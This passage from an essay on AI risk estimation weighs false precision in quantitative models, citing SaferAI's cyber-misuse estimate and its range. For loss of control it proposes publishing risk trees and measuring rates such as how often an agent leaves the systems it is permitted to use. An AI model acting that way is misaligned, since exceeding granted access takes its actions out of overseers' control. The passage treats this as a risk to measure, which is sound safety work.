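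The usual objection to quantitative models is false precision, which critics also found in the Reactor Safety Study. Somebody will eventually quote SaferAI's estimate of $103 million without its range of $9 million to $1.7 billion. That range is probably too narrow, because it reflects the experts' uncertainty about the inputs but not the chance that the model's structure is wrong.

For cyber misuse, the estimates seem useful enough to justify that danger. A range spanning a factor of 200 does not look precise, and researchers will be able to test parts of the model every year against new data on ransoms and recovery costs. For loss of control, a single overall probability would mostly reflect its author's opinions. Developers could instead publish the tree, mark which branches evidence supports, and report the few rates they can measure, such as how often an agent leaves the systems it has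 permission to use.
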